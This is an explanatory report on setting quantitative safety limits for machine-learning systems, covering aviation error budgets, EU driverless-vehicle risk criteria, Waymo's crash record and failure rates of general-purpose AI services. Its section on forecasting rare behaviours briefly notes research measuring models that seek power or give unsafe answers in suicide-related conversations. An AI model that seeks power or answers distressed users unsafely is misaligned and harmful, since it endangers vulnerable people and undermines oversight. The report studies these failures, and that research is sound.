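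Zhao and colleagues also propose a less drastic way to handle updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal but has only a weaker, indirect reason to trust the new one.

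### From a classifier's errors to a hazard

Developers of machine-learning systems usually report the share of inputs that a model gets wrong, which is different from a hazard rate. A camera system that misreads one image in 1,000 and processes ten images a second makes 36 errors an hour. Most of these errors may be harmless because the system reads the next image correctly.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a model's allowed miss rate from a system's safety limit, using the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a failure of the warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. When that limit is divided among the system's parts, the sign detector can miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

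The detector examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if at least six show a detection, so it misses the sign only if it fails on seven or more. If each image has an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of missing the sign is about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. Pai therefore permits an error rate of 10% per image, which is 500 times the rate permitted per taxi operation.

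Successive images aren't independent, though, because they show the same sign in the same light. Glare that hides the sign in one image may hide it in all 12. If the detector always missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, it could miss 10% of signs and still meet the 10% limit per image.

Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the independent model only to set the requirement. Testers must then check the detector on realistic image sequences. By the rule of three, showing that it misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000 would take 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. This kind of test is feasible for a minor failure condition but not for a catastrophic one.

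Aviation has no settled rules for AI systems. EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Pai notes that the guidance proposes linking safety limits to model performance but doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. Two industry committees, SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe, are writing a joint standard, which was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025.

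According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance, and makers will probably begin with narrow uses that engineers can verify thoroughly. Retraining is one of the open questions, since a retrained model may behave differently from the one regulators approved.

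## Safety targets for driverless vehicle fleets

A manufacturer that wants to sell driverless vehicles in the EU must choose its own acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk at or below which a system may enter service. This requirement comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that carry people or goods without a driver in a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer has to consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, wherever such information exists. A footnote gives an example of a criterion it could use:

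10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours

This is not a legal limit, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

### Where the EU figure comes from

The Commission drew the figure from EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, explains that the figure counts deaths among all road users involved in an accident.

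Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that an average for the whole transport system may not suit a particular vehicle on particular roads. They suggest comparing robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses, and driverless trucks with ordinary trucks. The data also mix competent, careful drivers with everyone else, and don't show which crashes the latest safety technology would have prevented. They say a manufacturer could set a stricter limit to compensate, and that tightening it over time may be good practice.

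None of this is binding, and a manufacturer can rely on expert judgment where data on comparable services are missing. Two makers of similar robotaxis could therefore choose different limits, as two makers of infusion pumps can.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment the European Commission adopted in March 2026, left the footnote unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step toward letting manufacturers sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h while parking themselves and must avoid colliding with anyone who crosses or stands in their path.

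Other driverless vehicles are still capped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. If 1,500 robotaxis each ran 15 hours a day, they would run 8.2 million hours in a year, and the example figure would allow 0.8 deaths in that time. The cap limits the harm an unsafe design could do in its first year. It also makes evidence slower to collect, since the same vehicles would have to run for more than three and a half years without a death to support the figure.

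### How often human drivers kill

The US road safety regulator estimates that 16,750 people died in crashes in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the hourly rate is

1.02 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

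If US human drivers average 30 miles per hour, their rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the EU's example is about a third of that. If they average 15 miles per hour, their rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the EU's example is about two-thirds of it. A manufacturer can therefore make the same vehicle look better or worse against human drivers by assuming a different speed.

A national death rate is also an awkward benchmark for a single fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. That is one death in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, but it has to count deaths in collisions with other people's cars. Waymo explains on its safety data page that the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles involved in crashes per mile. Since the average US crash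 involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing a fleet with the number of crashes per mile would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports how often human drivers were involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in the urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the national death rate. The difference is due partly to the way of counting and partly to the places and years covered.

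### Two stricter figures

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for failures of electronic systems, sets hourly limits on random hardware failures. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. In the highest grade, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The limit for the next grade down is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

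The 10⁻⁸ limit is a tenth of the EU's example, but it applies to each hazard separately. A car with ten hazards in the highest grade, each exactly at the limit, would have a dangerous hardware failure every 10 million hours on average, and only some of those failures would kill anyone. The limit also excludes software errors and cases where everything works as designed but the car misjudges a pedestrian, so a car could meet it and still drive badly.

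Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a much lower death rate in 2017. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the human rate at about 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. They argued that society would accept driverless cars only if they were a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹. Based on the 2026 US figures and a speed of 30 miles per hour, 10⁻⁹ would be about 300 times safer than human driving.

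"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017) sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving and argues that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by test driving. It instead proposes formal rules for following distance and right of way, under which a car that perceives the road correctly never causes a crash. Mistakes in perception could still cause crashes, and the paper proposes to make them rare by combining separate sensing systems. The calculation then assumes that those systems fail independently, a doubtful assumption that aviation's two-channel designs also make.

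The target of making cars a thousand times safer than a human driver was based on a guess about public opinion. If a car ten times safer were ready years earlier, waiting for the better car would lead to more deaths.

### What these limits would allow Waymo

A 2026 recall covered 4,488 Waymo vehicles. If each operates for 15 hours a day, the fleet runs for

4,488 × 15 × 365 ≈ 25 million hours a year

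The table applies three of the rates above to this fleet. The last column comes from the rule of three.

| Limit | Deaths per hour | Deaths allowed a year | Time without a death needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average at 30 mph | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 | 5 months |
| EU example | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 445 days |
| Mobileye's proposal | 10⁻⁹ | 0.025 | 122 years |

Waymo's mileage suggests that 15 hours a day is too high, unless it includes a lot of waiting. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. The difference of 50.7 million miles is about 124 miles per vehicle per day, which would average about 8 miles per hour over 15 hours.

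If the cars average 15 miles per hour while driving, they drive for about eight hours a day, and the fleet accumulates 13.5 million hours a year. The EU's example would then allow 1.4 deaths a year instead of 2.5, and the fleet would have to go about 800 days without a death, instead of 445, to support it.

Counting waiting time as operation makes the limit much looser. At their current pace, Waymo's cars drive about 203 million miles a year, so 2.5 deaths a year would be 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is worse than the US average of 1.02. An operator that counted every hour its cars were switched on could meet the EU's example limit and still exceed that average, so a regulator that adopts an hourly limit has to define an operating hour first.

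A fleet safety target must also specify which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the EU's example target counts deaths regardless of fault. Excluding such deaths would make the rate a better measure of how the cars drive. However, it would also give the operator a strong interest in how blame is assigned, and the human benchmark would need the same exclusions.

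### The average driver and the careful driver

The easiest standard to test is whether driverless cars crash less than the average driver, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low". GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, makes the opposite complaint in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths human drivers cause.

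Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulation compares these cars with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The review attributes the same definition to the EU regulation, but the EU regulation's published definition mentions only a manually driven vehicle. The EU regulation includes careful driving among the data a manufacturer must consider.

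Matching careful drivers could be a much stricter standard than matching the average driver. Suppose that impaired, distracted and reckless drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 60% of deaths. The other drivers would then cause 40% of deaths over 90% of the miles, so their rate would be 44% of the average, or about 0.45 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 660 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as these careful drivers, compared with 290 million to match the average driver.

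These percentages are invented, and it would be hard to replace them with real ones. Police often record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers travel without crashing. Waymo uses simulated conflicts to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It says there isn't enough data on how many miles people drive in that state to turn the model into a crash rate.

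The careful-driver standard is easier to apply to one situation at a time. UN Regulation No. 157 includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk when another car cuts in, and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. The automated car should avoid any crash that the model driver would avoid.

The EU regulation has a similar test based on what the vehicle's brakes can do. Let v be the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the car that cuts in, and b the hardest it can brake. It must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

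v/(2b) + the delay before braking starts + half the time the brakes take to reach full force

For a robotaxi closing at 60 km/h and able to brake at 6 m/s², the limit is 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, it is 3.63 seconds, because the regulation assumes the shuttle brakes at only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in. The shuttle can therefore hit a car that cuts in three seconds ahead of it without failing the test.

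Testers can check such a rule on a track in a day. But no list of tests covers every situation, so the EU also requires an estimate of the remaining risk.

### Harm that an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on any overall average because a fleet can reduce total deaths while increasing them for a particular group. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars killed 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 40% while pedestrian deaths doubled. The added risk would fall on people who may never have chosen to use a driverless car.

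Koopman argues that a good safety record doesn't excuse negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing out that he is safer than average, and Koopman thinks a company whose car does the same shouldn't be able to either.

According to Nolte and colleagues, Koopman and the law professor William Widen want definitions of safety to cover more than the net amount of harm. Nolte's group agrees that purely technical definitions can be too narrow. But they think the pair's broader concept of "loss" mostly moves the difficulty into a new term, and that existing definitions of risk allow for harm to other things people value. They also point out that an extremely cautious car would be of little use as transport, so developers have to accept some risk.

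A regulator can address the first objection by setting a separate limit for each group. The EU regulation partly addresses it by barring a vehicle from prioritizing the lives of its occupants over those of people outside. But separate limits require much more data. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, so the study could not show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's later data are much clearer. Nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the human benchmark.

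Separate limits don't answer the objection about negligence. To answer it, someone has to investigate individual crashes and judge whether a competent driver would have acted as the vehicle did.

### Waymo's crash record

The most useful independent comparison is the IIHS study, because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count. US rules required Waymo to report contacts so minor that a human driver would never call the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other driverless or test fleets, and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them.

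Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

Waymo's own published comparison covers more than five times the distance. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo suspended service in 2026. The intervals in the last column come from applying the exact Poisson method to Waymo's crash counts and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

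| | IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 81% (68 to 89%) | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death | not given | 95% (85 to 99%) |

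The two comparisons show nearly the same reduction, even though their crash rates differ by more than a factor of two. The rates differ partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while IIHS left out minor incidents that people would not normally report. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, but Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, since a taxi service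 in a busy downtown should not be compared with quiet suburbs, but it makes the result depend on the company's model. With the IIHS benchmark, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer in its own analysis.

IIHS found that Waymo's rate of crashes of all severities that a person would report was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA suggests that the gap between the cities may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but this was based on only two crashes.

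Neither comparison could adjust for the time of day, and the IIHS judgments about which crashes to count were subjective. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Sending an empty car does spare a human driver from the risk, but it makes the software look better at avoiding injury than it is. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, which it publishes voluntarily.

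In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems fair, because the reduction in injury crashes is too large for any of these problems to explain, but it applies to one company's cars on city streets with hardly any snow.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving Waymo, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so a fleet with the human rate would have none 33% of the time. Waymo's longer record includes about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. At the human rate from the IIHS study, it would include about six fatal crashes. Even if all three crashes were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

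The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since similar crashes cause both. But this is an inference, and the record is too short to support the EU's example directly. At 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours, and 30 million would be required even if nobody had died. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles.

Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release using a safety case, which sets out its tests and arguments. It uses these crash-record comparisons only after release, to check that its process works.

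### Tesla, Cruise and the Chinese fleets

For other fleets, the main obstacle is missing mileage data. IIHS identified 64 reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and 41 involving those of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Without Cruise's mileage, the researchers could not tell which company crashed more often per mile. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to.

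This makes it impossible to calculate a comparable rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla publishes safety statistics for its driver-assistance software, but those cars have a person at the wheel who is supposed to correct mistakes. The statistics therefore measure the software and the driver together, much as Utah's early prescription results measure the AI and the doctors together.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run large robotaxi services in China, where the US reporting rules don't apply. Researchers lack mileage and comparable crash reports for those fleets, so they can't use the IIHS method on them. Claims that a Chinese fleet is safer or more dangerous than Waymo's currently rest on what each company chooses to publish.

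Teoh and colleagues want every US operator to report its mileage by month and location, with separate figures for cars with a human supervisor. They also warn that their method will become impractical as fleets grow and crashes increase, because three people had to read and agree on hundreds of crash descriptions.

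## Failure rates and tolerances for general-purpose AI services

A robotaxi carries one party at a time, so an operator counting its hours only has to decide whether to include time spent waiting. A chatbot service may hold millions of conversations at once on shared machines. Its operator could count server hours, user hours, requests or finished tasks, and each would give a different failure rate.

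### Choosing a unit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people use a service for 100 million hours a day and send 20 requests an hour. Suppose also that a typical task takes ten requests, each server handles 100 people at once, and the service causes an average of 36.5 deaths a year.

| Unit | Amount of use a year | Deaths per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Server-hour | 365 million | 10⁻⁷ |
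| User-hour | 36.5 billion | 10⁻⁹ |
| Task | 73 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Request | 730 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The service just meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic failure condition when its failure rate is calculated per user-hour. The same number of deaths gives a rate 100 times that limit when calculated per server-hour.

Server-hours are the worst choice for a safety limit. If engineers made each server handle twice as many people, the failure rate per server-hour would double even though nobody was in more danger. User-hours suit conversations, where harm can build up over a long exchange, but they don't count the work of an agent that runs overnight while its owner sleeps. Counting tasks or individual actions makes more sense for agents. Counting requests suits harm that comes from a single wrong answer.

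A limit borrowed from aviation looks lax at this scale, whatever the unit. Someone who used the service for an hour a day would have about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of dying because of it each year, far below the 1 in 10,000 that Britain's HSE sets as the limit for members of the public. Yet the service would kill about 37 people a year across all its users. Reducing that to one death every ten years would require a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per user-hour.

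Scale does make evidence quicker to collect. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which this service would accumulate in 30 days. But while an airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, a chatbot company seldom learns what a user did after closing the window, so 30 days without a reported death may only mean that nobody reported one.

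### Task lengths as half-lives

Researchers know much more about how often AI agents fail to finish tasks than about how often they hurt people. The best-known measurements of task failure come from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and fits a curve to a model's success rate at different lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

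Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to convert an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, into a failure rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, then its time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many steps, and failure at any one of them can ruin the whole attempt.

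METR can no longer measure the best models' horizons well. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. With 16 hours as the half-life, the failure rate is

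ln 2 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.043 per hour

or 4.3 failures per 100 hours of human-equivalent work. Most of these failures are probably unfinished or broken programs, so the closest comparison is aviation's limit of 10⁻³ for minor conditions, which this rate exceeds 43-fold. The hours are also a person's hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast would fail about 0.22 times per hour on the clock.

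The constant failure rate never fitted the data perfectly. Under a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found 80% horizons only a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found an exponent below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. With an exponent of 0.6, the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task.

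The table shows how long a task can be at each success rate if the 50% horizon is 16 hours. METR uses a log-logistic curve, and the last column assumes that its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, exponent 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1.8 hours |
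| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, yet Ord reports a 20-fold gap between the 99% horizons they predict. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A half-life is therefore a poor basis for estimating rare failures.

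The failure rate may appear to fall only because it is averaged over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.01 per hour and the other half a rate of 1. The average starts at about 0.5. After five hours the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, and the average among the remaining tasks is 0.017, although no task's own rate has changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't rule it out, or even rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

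Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Two runs both succeed 25% of the time if every task of a given length has a 50% success rate, but 50% of the time if half the tasks always succeed and half always fail. Ruiqi Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's data and found evidence that the failure rate rises during a task for all five of the most capable models in the older data and three of five in the newer data.

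That conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Ruiqi Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect. The largest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. A model's failure rate on a given step can therefore depend on how much work comes after it, so no single hourly figure describes even this simple task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the failure rate rises over successive steps, with performance collapsing in as few as 16 steps when the agent directs itself.

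The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would mean a 16-hour half-life could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, with a failure rate between 0.10 and 0.019 per hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate per minute.

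Real work appears to be much harder than METR's tasks. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models at only about 12 minutes on the company's internal work. At a constant failure rate, that is 1.1 failures per hour, about 26 times the rate implied by a 16-hour half-life. The two figures measure different things, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But a regulator would care more about the figure for internal work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

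### Right once and right every time

A success rate of 50% can mean that an agent completes each task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task doesn't help if the agent always fails it. Running an agent twice and comparing the results is also a much weaker safeguard than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest, because both runs tend to fail on the same tasks.

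A stricter score counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on every repeated try. Ruiqi Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that the task length at which an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding on all four tries was, on average, less than half the length at which it had a 50% chance of succeeding on one. A single-try score fairly estimates how often the next answer will be wrong, while the stricter score is closer to the share of questions a model reliably answers correctly. If a model occasionally fails on a common question, a service with millions of users will encounter that failure.

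A model's overall failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If a model made most of its mistakes on images, its overall rate would overstate the failure rate of a service that handles only text and understate that of a service that reads photographs of medicine labels.

Reliability may also improve more slowly than ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks, measuring whether each agent repeated its results, coped with small changes, failed predictably and limited the damage when it went wrong. Recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

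### Forecasting failures too rare to test

If a company tests 1,000 requests before release and sees no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the invented service above could still give up to 6 million dangerous answers a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A tester can multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a particular dangerous answer to calculate the chance that a request produces it, even if that chance is one in a trillion. For broader kinds of bad behavior, the tester has to estimate the chance by sampling many answers to the same request.

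The forecast uses the riskiest requests in the test. Let p be the highest probability of a dangerous answer among n requests. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, to argue that the score −ln(−ln p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of n. This means that ln(1/p) should shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability p of 10⁻¹² of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Then ln(1/p) falls by a quarter, from 27.6 to 20.7. If it falls by a quarter for each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 8.7 at a million. The riskiest request in a million would then produce the dangerous answer about once in 6,300 tries, although a tester could have run the original thousand for years without seeing it.

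The forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more requests than the researchers had tested, on behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, but small errors grow quickly. If ln(1/p) falls by 20% each time, the result at a million requests is once in about 40,000 tries. If it falls by 30%, the result is once in about 1,200.

A thousandfold extrapolation from 1,000 test requests covers a million requests, which the hypothetical service receives in only 43 seconds. To forecast a single day, the company would have to test 2 million requests. The test requests must resemble what real users will ask, and the tester has to know which dangerous answers to look for. The method is useful as an early warning, but it can't certify a failure rate per user-hour.

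### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which contains some of the few real figures for how often dangerous situations arise in chatbot conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
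|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The two suicide figures have slightly different definitions. The figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

These figures are demand rates, which measure how often ChatGPT has to respond safely to someone in distress. To keep the rate of harm low, it must do so almost every time. If it responded unsafely to one in 1,000 of the people with suicidal plans, that would be 1,200 people a week.

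In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis and mania, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. The 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm does not show how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Nobody outside the company can calculate that number without the failure rate on ordinary conversations.

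A bad answer is also hard to define. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other in only 71 to 77% of cases. A regulator could still set a limit on bad answers per conversation with a person in distress, graded by severity. A rate per user-hour would mostly depend on how many untroubled people use the service.

### Proposed limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may be, to help set capability thresholds. Capability thresholds specify the abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that require a developer to add safeguards. The paper recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

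That is a sensible division for now, but it can leave the acceptable amount of harm unstated. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. It doesn't measure how many people would misuse the capability or how often they would succeed. They suggest that developers model each path from hazard to harm, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with tolerances fixed in advance.

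Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability limits with some absolute requirements, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. They doubt that developers can give strong guarantees of this kind for current AI models, whose inner workings nobody designed by hand.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers decide how much risk to accept, much as ISO 14971 does for makers of medical devices. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable, and allow a margin for error. The code doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could reach different decisions about similar models and both comply.

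Two state measures passed in 2025 define catastrophe by its size but don't give an acceptable frequency. California's SB 53 covers certain kinds of incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill that New York's legislature passed sets the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

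A severity threshold for single incidents also leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time. The hypothetical service that kills 37 people a year in separate conversations would never meet California's legal threshold for a catastrophe, however many people it killed in total.

A frequency to add would be easy to calculate. HSE's proposed limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Spread over 36.5 billion user-hours a year, that is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. No test could come close to showing that a service meets this limit, so the operator would have to rely on safeguards that prevent one mistake from reaching 50 people.

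### A software certificate at one in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions it covers. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the model meets the limit. Their example is the vision system of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour taken from aviation.

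The test starts with images in which the neural network correctly detects a pedestrian. The tester adds random glare, scratches or noise to each image many times and records the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the tester can use its tail to estimate how often the wrong answer would outscore the correct one. The tester then averages these estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The network passes if the bound is at or below the limit.

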